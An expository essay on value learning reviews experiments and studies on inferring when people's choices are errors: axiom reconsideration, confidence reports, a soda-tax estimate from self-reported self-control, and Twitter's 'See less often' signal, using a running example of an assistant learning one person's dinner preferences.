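A revised choice is weak evidence of a mistake if the person would have revised it for some other reason. The most obvious such reason is deference to the experimenter. Reversed rules measure this deference, and a neutral screen should reduce it. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't set a preferred direction for revisions and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. But their instructions explained mixtures with a rule that someone who prefers black to grey should also prefer a mixture of black and grey to grey alone, and added that "many people would find this to be a desirable rule". That rule is a special case of independence, one of the axioms the participants were about to judge. The wording may have had little effect, but it shows that instructions meant to explain a principle can easily end up recommending it.

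People may also want to look consistent. Giving them the option to drop the rule helps address this, because someone who cares only about consistency can drop it without calling any choice a mistake. In the original laboratory experiment, 79 per cent of the revisions that restored consistency with a real axiom changed the lottery choices and kept the rule, compared with 36 per cent for the reversed rules. A general wish to look consistent wouldn't explain that difference.

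Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students who attended both sessions revised 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs, so they weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked. They might still have wanted to look consistent, since the consistent pairs had nothing to fix. Better evidence against that explanation comes from the one axiom for which reconsideration had no effect, which requires people to choose the same way at a given point whether or not they can see what might have happened earlier instead. The students kept violating it through every round in both sessions, which is hard to explain if they just wanted to look consistent.

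A third possibility is that the procedure creates the preference it seems to uncover. Few people have a view on branch independence before they take part in an experiment about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants about the rules before showing them the conflicts, so participants were responding to their own earlier opinion instead of a new argument, but they may have formed that opinion only minutes before. Asking participants to come back and make new choices can show whether a revision lasts. Benjamin and colleagues collected such choices, although the low rates at the end of their second session also reflect another round of reconsideration.

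Whether a new preference matters depends on what the verdict is for. Itzhak Gilboa, a decision theorist, proposed in 2010 that a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it once they understood the axiom and what it implied. On that definition, it makes no difference whether the explanation revealed a preference or created one. The difference does matter when a value learner uses the verdict to label an earlier choice. If the explanation gave the person a new preference, the original choice was no more an error than Maya's choice of a curry she stopped liking the next day.

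Fatigue mostly has the opposite effect, because tired people leave mistakes uncorrected. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to reconsider an axiom and 40 per cent at their last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the share they left alone rose from 33 to 65 per cent. An experimenter can reduce fatigue by asking about fewer conflicts, but checks such as consistent pairs and reversed rules make the session longer.

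Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants choose between $1 and being paid according to their revised choices, and 46 per cent gave up the dollar for at least one axiom. The rest always took the dollar, perhaps because they trusted their original choices or doubted that revising them would be worth that much.

Other data on who revised, and how fast, are harder to interpret. In the online study of independence, people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their lottery choices in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. People with above-average scores did the two about equally often. Participants who changed their choices to fit the rule made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick revision may show a strong preference for the rule. It could equally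 show quick deference, and the participants who thought longer were the ones who decided that the rule was wrong.

### Putting Maya's own evenings to her

A learner could adapt the procedure to the dispute between the error account and the effort account. The principle would be that tiredness shouldn't affect whether Maya cooks. On a Sunday when she is rested, the assistant could offer to apply this principle on a few randomly chosen tired evenings, by arranging whatever dinner she says she would want if she were rested. Accepting could mean an unpleasant evening in the kitchen, so it would be stronger evidence that she endorses the principle than merely agreeing with a statement of it. The assistant would also offer the reverse rule, arranging the dinner she would not have wanted if rested, to check whether she accepts anything it proposes.

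The learner would then show her the figures for her tired and rested evenings. If she keeps the principle and asks for help in following it, her verdict supports the error account. If she drops the principle because cooking really is worse when she is tired, her verdict supports the effort account. If she changes neither the principle nor her choices, the learner should barely update, because many people didn't revise even their choices of dominated lotteries. A verdict for the error account would apply to the pattern as a whole, so the learner still wouldn't know which of the 32 tired orders were mistakes.

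Maya's verdict is also harder to defend than a verdict about lotteries. Someone who reconsiders two lotteries on a screen has all the information they had when they first chose, plus the axiom and a view of both choices. On Sunday Maya can see the pattern in her orders, which she couldn't when she chose the takeaway, but she can no longer feel how unappealing the kitchen is on a tired Wednesday. The learner could show her the same figures on a tired evening and ask again. If the two verdicts differ, the learner has the same problem as with a craving that Maya regrets at breakfast.

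## Asking people how confident they are in a choice

Few people would say "I chose badly" about a dinner they enjoyed, but many would admit, "I'm not sure that was my best choice." The second statement is a milder error report. A learner can get one after every choice by asking a question that takes seconds to answer, without having to find two choices that conflict. The answer can be a number, so the learner could treat an order Maya is 40 per cent sure about as more suspect than one she is 90 per cent sure about.

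### How doubt became a sign of error

The practice of asking people how sure they are dates back to work by Peirce and Jastrow in 1884, according to Bernheim and colleagues. In simple perceptual tasks, people who feel surer are often more accurate. More recently, economists have asked the same question about choices that have no right answer.

In standard economic theory, someone who takes a gamble knows that it may turn out badly but never doubts that taking it was the best decision. In most behavioural economists' models, people make systematic mistakes but don't worry about making them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) set out to measure this worry. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's uncertainty about which decision would be best by their own standards, given what they know.

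In one experiment, 500 people put a value on lotteries that paid between $15 and $25 with some probability and otherwise nothing. Someone who said that a lottery was worth the same to them as a guaranteed $12 then stated how certain they were that they really valued it between $11.50 and $12.50, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five. Their cognitive uncertainty was 100 per cent minus their answer. People reported some uncertainty about more than 80 per cent of these valuations. Those who were uncertain tended to give different answers when they faced the same problem again.

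The uncertain valuations responded too little to the probabilities. Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which a person who finds a problem hard starts from a middling answer and adjusts it only part of the way:

average decision = λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × default

Here λ is the weight the person gives to their own reasoning, and it falls as the problem gets harder for them. Suppose a lottery pays $20 and the person cares only about the average payout. The lottery is worth $2 to them if the chance of winning is 10 per cent and $18 if it is 90 per cent. With a default of $10 and λ at one half, they will say it is worth $6 in the first case and $14 in the second. They will seem to seek risk in the first case and avoid it in the second, although they are indifferent to risk.

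The data fit this account well. The more uncertain people were, the less their valuations moved with the probabilities. When people reported no uncertainty, the median valuation showed almost none of the usual distortion. Making the problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as sums, raised uncertainty and made valuations less sensitive to the probabilities.

If the model is right, a value learner that knew λ and the default could undo the muting. In the example, it could recover the true $18 from the stated $14. But the measure combines several sources of doubt. Enke and Graeber list imperfect perception, trouble with the arithmetic, and people not knowing their own preferences. The learner should attribute bad arithmetic to the planner, but someone who doesn't know what they want may not have made an error at all.

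### Impatience and doubt

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) use people's doubt about their own choices as part of an argument that a well-known pattern of choices is a mistake. Suppose someone values $50 in a month's time at $46 today, and $50 in a year's time at $40. The first answer implies that delayed money loses 8 per cent of its value a month, or about 63 per cent a year, but the second implies a loss of only 20 per cent a year. This is the hyperbolic pattern that Evans and colleagues built into their model of the donut shop and the café. Most economists have explained it by what people want or by their lack of self-control. It could also be a muted response, in which people find delays hard to evaluate and so give answers that are too close together.

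In the 2024 version of the paper, 645 people made hypothetical choices between earlier and later payments and then said how certain they were of their valuations. They had some doubt about 75 per cent of these valuations. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the yearly impatience implied by the doubtful choices fell by a factor of 4.5, compared with a factor of 2 for the choices people were certain of. The researchers found the same link when they compared each person's more and less certain choices, so differences in taste between hesitant and confident people don't fully explain it. A second group of 500, who chose between real food-delivery vouchers, gave similar results.

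The researchers also had people repeat some choices. When people reported no doubt and gave the same answer twice, impatience fell with delay only a tenth as steeply as in the other choices. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for at least 90 per cent of the decline.

That conclusion assumes that the doubtful choices would have looked like the confident ones if people had made no errors. A comprehension check made sure that people weren't reporting doubts about whether the money would arrive, but they could still reasonably have doubted how much they would want it in seven years.

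Besides measuring confidence, they asked people to value immediate payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times" by 4 per cent each time, which comes to about $31. These payments involve no waiting, so neither temptation nor a preference for the present can affect how people value them. Yet the apparent impatience fell 86 per cent as fast as it did with real delays.

Another paper, *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* by Enke and Graeber, gives a reason to interpret doubt as suspected error. It found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. People who think they may have made a mistake should want advice, but people who hardly care which option they get might also follow it, since they lose little by doing so.

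### Three methods, two opposite verdicts

Bernheim and colleagues also used their experiments on gambles to test whether low confidence identifies improvable choices (those that perfect reasoning would have changed). The experiments covered more than 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices, some risky and some risk-free.

In a typical risky task, one option paid $16 for certain and the other gave a 50 per cent chance of $30. The gamble is worth $15 on average, so the certain amount is $1 more. In a companion task, the certain amount was $14, which is $1 less than the gamble's average. Across all the tasks, someone who cared only about the average would therefore take the safe option half the time. Anyone who takes it much more often is averse to risk even when little money is at stake. Other tasks multiplied both chances of winning by 0.2 to elicit the common-ratio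 pattern, in which people take the safer option less often when the chances are scaled down this way.

The risk-free tasks used the same numbers but involved no chance. A person might choose between $16 and an amount written as a formula that comes to $15. Both payments were certain, so choosing the smaller one was an error.

The researchers then applied three methods for finding improvable choices. They checked understanding by having people fill in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it paid. They measured confidence by asking, "how confident do you feel about this choice?", on a scale from 0 to 100. They applied pattern matching by looking for the patterns from the risky choices among the errors in the risk-free tasks.

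| Method | How often people took the safe option | Drop after scaling (the common-ratio pattern) | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | 15 points, against 8 | Misunderstanding doesn't explain either pattern |
| Reading confidence | 78% at a confidence of 50 or more, 43% below 50 | 19 points, against −15 | People err when they *don't* show the patterns |
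| Matching patterns | 76% in risky tasks, 64% in risk-free ones | 17 points, against 14 | People err when they show the patterns |

An economist who threw out the low-confidence choices would conclude that people dislike risk even more than their choices suggest, while one who trusted pattern matching would conclude that much of this dislike is an error. A value learner would face the same problem when deciding whether to protect people from small risks or persuade them to take more.

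Checking people's understanding missed too many mistakes to settle the dispute. In the risk-free tasks, people who filled in the tables as they went chose wrongly 11 per cent of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases they had filled in the table correctly. Bernheim and colleagues expect the method to miss more mistakes with real gambles, where there are more ways to go wrong.

### What people meant by low confidence

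To find out why people lacked confidence, the researchers gave 600 new participants ten tasks each. They then returned to the three risky and three risk-free choices that each person was least sure of, excluding any made with full confidence, and asked the person to rate eight possible reasons from 1 to 7. Someone who doesn't understand a question about confidence may not understand one about reasons either, so the researchers first illustrated each reason with a story about a man called Chris choosing between two social events. They also set a four-question quiz, and 83 per cent of participants got at least three answers right.

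The first two columns below follow the researchers' scheme. The last adds what a value learner could take from each reason.

| Reason for the doubt | Does the person suspect a better choice? | What a learner could infer |
|---|---|---|
| I may have misunderstood the options | Yes | A possible false belief |
| I may have applied my own criteria wrongly | Yes | A possible error in the planner |
| I hadn't thought hard enough about what I want | Yes | The choice may not reflect the person's values |
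| I used a mental shortcut | Yes | A possible bias, if it recurs |
| There is more than one right way to weigh what matters | No | The reward function may be unsettled |
| I don't know how each outcome will feel | No | The person lacks information about the future |
| The option I chose may turn out badly | No | The person knowingly took a risk |
| The options are about equally good | No | The gap in value is small |

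For the risky choices, a reason that implied a better choice got the top rating in 22 per cent of cases, while a reason that didn't imply one got it in 87 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because of ties.) In half of all cases, the top reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. A learner that labelled all these choices as errors would be wrong about most of them, according to the people who made them.

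People meant something different when they doubted their risk-free choices than when they doubted their gambles. In 52 per cent of risk-free cases, their top reason implied that a better choice was available, mostly because they thought they might have misunderstood the options or relied on a shortcut. In the main experiment, confidence correlated at 0.25 with choosing correctly in the risk-free tasks, but when asked the same question about gambles, people often answer about luck.

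The wording could be at fault, since "how confident do you feel" is vague. Bernheim and colleagues therefore asked another 349 people a more careful question, taken from earlier work by Enke and others. It asks how certain the person is that an option "is actually your best decision, given your preferences and the available information". Participants also had to answer a question showing they understood that their certainty shouldn't depend on how likely they were to be paid, and 97 per cent passed at the first attempt. In 45 per cent of cases, they still said that a top reason was not knowing what they would get.

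The researchers say that this essentially replicates their first result. But the share of risky choices whose top reason implied a better choice rose from 22 to 38 per cent, a large improvement for one change of wording. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain all of the increase.

These percentages have two other limits. They cover any doubt at all, so a person who felt 95 per cent confident could count as unsure, and choices with a confidence of 20 might include many more suspected errors. The reasons are also people's statements about their own statements, which is the kind of evidence Armstrong worried about when he considered asking people whether their regret was sincere. Bernheim and colleagues answer that anyone who distrusts the stated reasons can't rule out the innocent ones, and so still has no grounds for treating low confidence as a sign of error. That is a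 fair reply to someone who wants to overrule people's choices, but it doesn't give a learner the true percentage.

### How the methods came to disagree

Fear of a bad outcome can produce the confidence verdict even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 70 of 100 people take a certain $16 and 30 take the gamble, and none of them is making an error. Everyone who takes the certain money feels confident because they have nothing to worry about, but half of the gamblers feel unconfident. Removing the unconfident choices leaves 70 safe choices out of 85, or 82 per cent. In the scaled-down version both options are gambles, so doubt is about equally common whichever one people choose. If 55 per cent took the safer option there, the share is still 55 per cent after the unconfident choices are removed. The removal has therefore increased the drop after scaling from 15 points to 27.

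The same filter would lead to a wrong conclusion about Maya. Suppose 30 of her 50 takeaways come from her usual restaurant and 20 from places she has never tried. She feels 90 per cent confident about the usual curry and 40 per cent confident about each new dish, because she can't tell whether she will like it. A learner that discards every choice made with less than 50 per cent confidence will infer that she never wants to try anything new.

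The pattern-matching verdict came largely from people mistaking risk-free tasks for gambles, as described above. Those who filled in the tables as they chose misread 12 per cent of the risk-free tasks as gambles. In those tasks they took the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, and the rate dropped by 23 points after scaling. In the tasks they recognised as risk-free, the figures were 53 per cent and 4 points, close to those for someone who always took the larger amount.

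Some of the remaining errors seem to come from people distrusting their own arithmetic. In a later experiment with 375 people, the second option was sometimes larger by their own calculations. In those cases, they chose it 93 per cent of the time when the screen showed its value as a plain number, but only 84 per cent of the time when they had to work the value out.

### What the criticism leaves standing

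These two methods don't establish that avoiding small risks is a mistake, or that not avoiding them is one. Nor does any of this show that avoiding small risks is a sound preference.

Bernheim and colleagues say they haven't ruled out a link between low confidence and muted responses. They found one in the risk-free tasks, where less confident people responded less when the fixed amount changed by $2. With real gambles, less confident people responded more. This may be because people who always take the certain money feel sure of their choice and don't react to $2, while people who find the options close feel less sure and do react. The reversal was weaker with the more careful wording, and for the scaled-down gambles it was too small to distinguish from chance.

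Enke and Graeber, as well as Enke and colleagues, asked people whether a stated value was accurate rather than whether a choice was right. People may be less likely to mistake that question for one about luck. The experiments on gambles didn't test that wording or involve delays. They give us a reason to check what people meant when they doubted their valuations of delayed money, but they don't show that those people meant something other than that they might have made a mistake.

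The criticism of pattern matching also doesn't easily apply to the "shrunk" payments. The main comparison used only the tasks each person saw first. People who valued shrunk payments first didn't know that questions about delays were coming, so they had little reason to mistake shrinking for waiting. Similar errors in the two tasks could still have different causes, and Bernheim and colleagues would want evidence that the cause was the same.

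Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Ryan Oprea's data on gambles and found that the matching patterns came disproportionately from people who failed comprehension questions. Oprea, who co-wrote the paper on delays, defended pattern matching against this critique in 2025. According to Bernheim and colleagues, he argued that such people are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task, and that corrective feedback on the quiz had cleared up their misunderstandings.

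The newer experiments are evidence against both arguments. If careless people produced the patterns in all the tasks, the patterns in real gambles should be weaker among people who made no quiz errors. They were slightly stronger in these experiments, though somewhat weaker in Oprea's own data. People who got a quiz question about the risk-free tasks wrong still misread 27 per cent of those tasks as risky after being corrected, compared with 5 per cent for everyone else.

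### A more direct question

The learner could use the definition of an improvable choice to ask Maya a better question than "How confident are you?": "Suppose someone wanted exactly what you wanted last night, was just as tired and knew what you knew, but could think it all through without effort. Would they have chosen differently?"

This makes explanations that don't involve a mistake much less plausible. If Maya worried only that the curry might arrive cold, the other person would face the same risk and would still order. If cooking and takeaway were about equally good, the other person couldn't do noticeably better. If tiredness made cooking too unpleasant, as the effort account claims, the other person would find it just as unpleasant. But if Maya missed an easy meal because she didn't stop to think, the other person would have found it. The learner should also accept "it was too close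 to matter" and "I don't know what I wanted" as answers, so that Maya doesn't have to choose yes or no when neither fits.

Bernheim and colleagues didn't ask anyone this question in their experiments. The careful wording they borrowed comes closest, but it asks how certain people are, which can lead them to think about everything uncertain in the situation. Bernheim and colleagues suggest asking people who report low confidence why they feel that way, and think it may be reasonable to discard a choice when the person admits not understanding the options. They are less hopeful about subtler questions, because it is hard to make sure everyone interprets them as intended.

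A researcher could test the direct question on choices where people may feel doubt because of fear of bad luck or indifference, but are very unlikely to have made an error. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a 90 per cent chance of $30 to a certain $5. The gamble may still pay nothing, so a question that picks up fear of bad luck will get doubtful answers, while a good one should get a firm "no". A choice between two identical payments of $10 would similarly test whether the question picks up indifference. The researcher knows which answers to the risk-free tasks are wrong, so those tasks could then be used to calculate the question's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

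Even if the question passed, it would reveal only the errors that people suspect. For example, Maya would sincerely answer "no" about the restaurant whose three good reviews all came from one blogger. The learner would also have to specify whether the imaginary person shares the aims Maya had at seven o'clock, including her craving, or those she had at lunch.

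## Two estimates that rely on what people say about their choices

Researchers have used statements like Maya's to produce numbers that a government or a company could act on. Economists asked Americans whether they drink too much soda and used the answers to estimate how heavily to tax it. Computer scientists used a "See less often" button on Twitter (now X) to estimate which notifications its users valued. Both teams needed several other assumptions to turn these statements into numbers, and some of those assumptions affected the result as much as the statements did.

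### From an admission to a tax

One argument for taxing sugary drinks is that people who drink them impose costs on others, for instance through shared health insurance. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, also wanted to count the harm people do to themselves by drinking more than they would with good information and full self-control. To include that harm in a tax, they had to measure the bias in cents per ounce.

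They surveyed more than 18,000 households in a market-research panel whose members scan their groceries at home, so they could compare people's answers with their purchases. One question asked how well this statement described the respondent: "I drink soda pop or other sugar-sweetened beverages more often than I should." The researchers converted the possible answers, "Definitely", "Mostly", "Somewhat" and "Not at all", to self-control scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Respondents also answered 28 questions about nutrition. They got about 70 per cent right on average, while the dietitians and nutritionists among them got about 92 per cent.

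The researchers then fitted a regression, which in their main version came out as roughly

ln(ounces bought + 1) = −0.85 × knowledge − 0.83 × self-control + controls + unexplained part

The controls included how much people liked soda, how much they cared about their health, their income and education, and the county they lived in. With these held fixed, people who knew more about nutrition or reported fewer self-control problems bought less soda.

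To estimate a household's unbiased consumption, the researchers gave it a dietitian's knowledge and a self-control score of 1, and kept everything else the same. For a shopper who gets 70 per cent of the nutrition questions right and answers "Somewhat", the extra knowledge lowers the logarithm of her purchases by 0.22 × 0.85, or 0.19, and full self-control lowers it by a third of 0.83, or 0.28. Together they reduce her purchases by about 37 per cent. For the average household, Allcott and colleagues estimated a reduction of 31 to 37 per cent, depending on the data they used.

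They converted the gap into money by asking what price rise would reduce purchases by the same amount:

bias in cents per ounce = price × gap in logarithms ÷ price elasticity

The price elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With a price of about 3.6 cents an ounce and an elasticity of about 1.4, the shopper's gap of 0.46 means that she buys soda as if each ounce were worth 1.2 cents more to her than it is. The researchers' estimates of the average bias ranged from 0.91 to 2.14 cents an ounce.

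In their main calculation, the average bias was about 0.93 cents and the health costs to other people were about 0.85 cents, which add up to 1.78 cents. The best federal tax was lower, at about 1.4 cents, because poorer households buy more sugary drinks and so would pay more of the tax. Other versions of the calculation gave 1 to 2.1 cents. A city's best tax could be as much as 60 per cent lower, because its residents can shop elsewhere.

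### If "should" means guilt

Each step from the survey to the tax depends on an assumption.

| Step | What the researchers had to assume |
|---|---|
| From an answer to a self-control score | "Should" refers to the drinker's own aims, "Not at all" means no bias, and the four answers are evenly spaced |
| From the scores to purchases | Among people with the same controls, those with lower scores don't buy more for some other reason, such as enjoying soda more |
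| From the average person to the unbiased one | Dietitians know what matters for this choice, and anyone who knew as much would respond like the people who already do |
| From purchases to cents | Removing a bias and raising the price by the matching amount have the same effect |
| From cents to a tax | A government should judge people's welfare by what they would choose without the bias |

The part of the estimate based on nutrition knowledge is easier to defend, because the questions have right answers and people who answer incorrectly may be misjudging how soda will affect them. The part based on self-control concerns temptation, and Bernheim and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove an error in such cases. It also relies on a general admission of poor self-control, which people might make because they feel guilty or because they know what they are supposed to say about soda.

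If only half of the link between self-control scores and purchases comes from a real lack of self-control, the bias of the shopper who answered "Somewhat" falls from 1.2 to about 0.8 cents an ounce. If none of it does, only the 0.5 cents from her nutrition knowledge remains.

Allcott and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the tax itself. Halving the self-control bias lowered the best tax from about 1.4 to 1.2 cents, and doubling the bias raised it to about 1.9 cents. When they counted only the bias from poor nutrition knowledge, the best tax was about 1 cent, so a legislator who distrusts the admissions entirely still has a case for a tax of that size. This result doesn't help much with value learning, which requires finding out whether these people want to drink less.

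Guilt may also make a bias appear where none exists, because people who drink more have more to feel guilty about. Suppose nobody makes mistakes about soda, and everyone gives the same answers about taste, health and nutrition. Half of them enjoy soda slightly more than the others do, but the difference is too small for the survey to detect. They buy 200 ounces a month as a result, while the others buy 100. Everyone has heard that 150 is the limit, so the heavier buyers answer "Definitely" and the lighter ones answer "Not at all".

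The regression would attribute the whole difference to self-control, with a coefficient of −0.69, not far from the real estimate of −0.83. The heavier buyers would appear to have a bias of 1.8 cents an ounce, and the average over both groups would be 0.9 cents, about what the researchers found in their main calculation. Yet everyone in this example buys exactly the amount that suits them. The controls for taste and health are meant to prevent this error, but they work only as far as they measure how much people enjoy soda.

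People can also err in the other direction. Someone who drinks too much without realising it will answer "Not at all", and the method will treat that person as having full self-control. Random mistakes in the answers also tend to weaken the measured link between self-control and purchases. To correct for these, the researchers used a second rating, since the survey also asked respondents about the other head of their household. A spouse's rating can reveal careless answers, but it is less useful for detecting answers distorted by guilt, because a couple who both believe that soda is shameful will rate each other by that standard too.

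### From a button to a probability

Twitter had to choose which posts to notify people about. Most platforms rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicking, replying or watching. But people reply to posts that make them angry and click on things just to find out what they are. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) instead tried to estimate the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it.

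They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no quantity, V, and chose one action as an anchor, a signal whose link to value they would assume from the start. The anchor, A, was pressing "See less often" on a notification. They assumed that

P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0

or, in words, that users never press the button on something they value. This is a narrower statement than "I drink more than I should", because it concerns one item and the user makes it on the spot. It isn't always an error report, since the user may not have chosen to do anything with the notification. But someone who opens a notification and then presses the button has come close to saying that opening it was a waste of time.

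The anchor gives the learner a sample of items to treat as worthless. Suppose users like 10 per cent of the posts they receive notifications about, but only 1 per cent of those on which they press the button. If liking and pressing the button are otherwise unrelated, then users like 1 per cent of all worthless posts. If half of all notifications are valuable, the worthless half contributes 0.5 percentage points of the 10. The other 9.5 must come from valuable posts, so the probability that a user valued a post they liked is 0.95. The anchor also prevents label swapping, because it specifies which hidden class contains the worthless items.

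The same calculation can give a negative probability for clicks. Say users click on 5 per cent of notifications overall but on 12 per cent of those they mark "See less often", because they look at a post before rejecting it. Clicks on the worthless half would then account for 6 percentage points of the 5 per cent total, which is impossible, and the estimated probability that a clicked post was valuable would be −0.2. When Milli and colleagues assumed that actions were related only through value, their estimate was −1.19 for clicks and also negative for most other actions.

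They fixed this by modelling which actions lead to which. In their full model, the chance of pressing the button can depend on whether the user saw the notification in the app, clicked on it there or opened it from the phone's home screen. The learner can then limit the comparison to posts that users clicked on. It treats the ones they rejected as a sample of the worthless ones and measures how often users liked, shared or replied to them.

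Milli and colleagues proved that this identifies the model, meaning that only one set of probabilities fits the data, under three conditions:

- The button carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- No other action depends on the button, which is plausible if pressing it is usually the last thing people do.
- Once a user has pressed the button, knowing whether they clicked first doesn't change the probability that they valued the item. (If that probability is zero, this holds automatically.)

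### The assumptions besides the anchor

The proof needs two more inputs that neither the button nor the ordinary data provides. One is the overall share of notifications that are valuable, which the researchers set at one half. The other is how often people click on valuable and worthless notifications. To estimate this, they compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that none of the random notifications were valuable and that half of the algorithm's were.

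For example, suppose users click on 3.5 per cent of random notifications and 5 per cent of the algorithm's. If random notifications are all worthless, the click rate for worthless items is 3.5 per cent. The rate for valuable ones must be 6.5 per cent, so that the two average 5. A clicked notification then has a 0.65 probability of being valuable, the same figure the researchers reported for clicks.

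The button, as the anchor, determines how the learner interprets what people do after clicking, but the estimated value of a click itself comes entirely from comparing random and chosen notifications. The researchers call this comparison a heuristic to use with care. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, people would click on its choices more often whether or not they valued them, and the model would wrongly count the extra clicks as evidence of value, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

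They fitted the model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. The table gives the probability that a user valued an item, given each action, with negative results set to zero. Without any information about the user's actions, the probability is 0.5.

| Action | All actions unrelated except through value | Ignoring that people look before pressing the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
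| Clicked on it in the app | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked it | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted it | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed on it for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Shared it with a comment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The full model also accounted for combinations of actions, which a fixed score for each action would not. When someone opened Twitter from a notification and then spent a long time in the app, the probability of value was 0.91. When they clicked on the notification while already in the app and then stayed a long time, the probability was 0.64, presumably because they might have stayed anyway.

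Milli and colleagues say the assumed share of valuable notifications matters little, because changing it only rescales the results. That is true if Twitter only wants to rank items, but not if a value learner wants to know whether a particular click was a mistake. If the share were 20 per cent instead of 50, the probability that a notification was valuable would fall from 0.95 to 0.92 after a like and from 0.65 to 0.44 after a click. A like would still be better evidence than a click, but the value learner would now conclude that most clicks were probably mistakes instead of probably good choices.

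The researchers list five kinds of evidence that could support their measure, including whether it predicts users' survey answers and whether users complain less when Twitter relies on it. They checked only whether the relationships inside the model made sense. For instance, every action except turning notifications off should make value more likely, and a like should count for more than a click. The full model passes, but they added the link between clicking and the button after an earlier version failed. They had a good reason to add it, since the data showed that people usually look first. But because the test had already guided the model's design, passing it is weak evidence that the model is right.

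### Who presses the button

Most people never use buttons of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most of them said that only a few per cent of users adjust what they see other than by choosing whom to follow. A Facebook analysis found that people use negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. People don't necessarily leave a setting alone because they are happy with it. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden.

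The Twitter method can work even if people rarely reject notifications, because the model never treats silence as approval, and a tiny share of a very large number of notifications is still a lot of data. But the rejected notifications must resemble the worthless ones that nobody rejected. Suppose the people who press the button are hard to please and like only 1 per cent of the worthless posts they see. Everyone else likes 6 per cent of theirs, perhaps to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely, two reasons that Milli and colleagues mention. If users like 10 per cent of posts overall, the model will again estimate a 0.95 probability that a liked post is valuable, when the correct figure is about 0.70.

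More data from the same few people would make the 0.95 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.70. Some users also press such buttons for reasons unrelated to their own tastes. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that people on Twitter reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause.

Some independent evidence supports treating negative feedback as meaningful. Facebook added to its ranking system a prediction of whether users would dismiss a post, for example by using the X in its corner. In surveys about individual posts, users' scores then rose by 3.3 per cent for whether a post was worth their time and by 3.9 per cent for whether it helped them understand political issues. The spread of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. This suggests that on average people dismiss posts they really don't want. But they may sometimes dismiss posts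 they value, and people who use the button may not be representative of those who don't.

A platform can avoid relying on volunteers by showing a question to a random sample of users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this and trained models to predict everyone else's answers. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The answers also depend on the wording, and users may respond quite differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the agreement between the answers and those measures isn't an independent check.

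### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

If people often engage with things they don't value, a feed built from their stated preferences should differ from one built from their clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one, without knowing which list it came from.

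They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also selected angrier posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. The conflict between what people did and what they said they wanted was concentrated in politics, so the data don't support the idea that engagement is mostly error.

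The researchers then took the roughly twenty posts each user had rated and picked the ten with the best ratings. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But the difference in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

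This preference for one's own side could be a considered value, or it could be another bias, one that affects people when they answer surveys as well as when they scroll. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. A learner that assumed people's statements correct their biases would do well in the Facebook case but might make the bias worse in the Twitter one.

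The Twitter result may also reflect the small selection of posts. Twitter's algorithm had supplied about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that the feeds participants curated contained about as many opposing views as a feed that maximised engagement. Participants said they wanted political variety, though 30 per cent of those interviewed were independents, who may be more open to it. Feeds based on their stated preferences differed from the engagement feed more than a random selection did.

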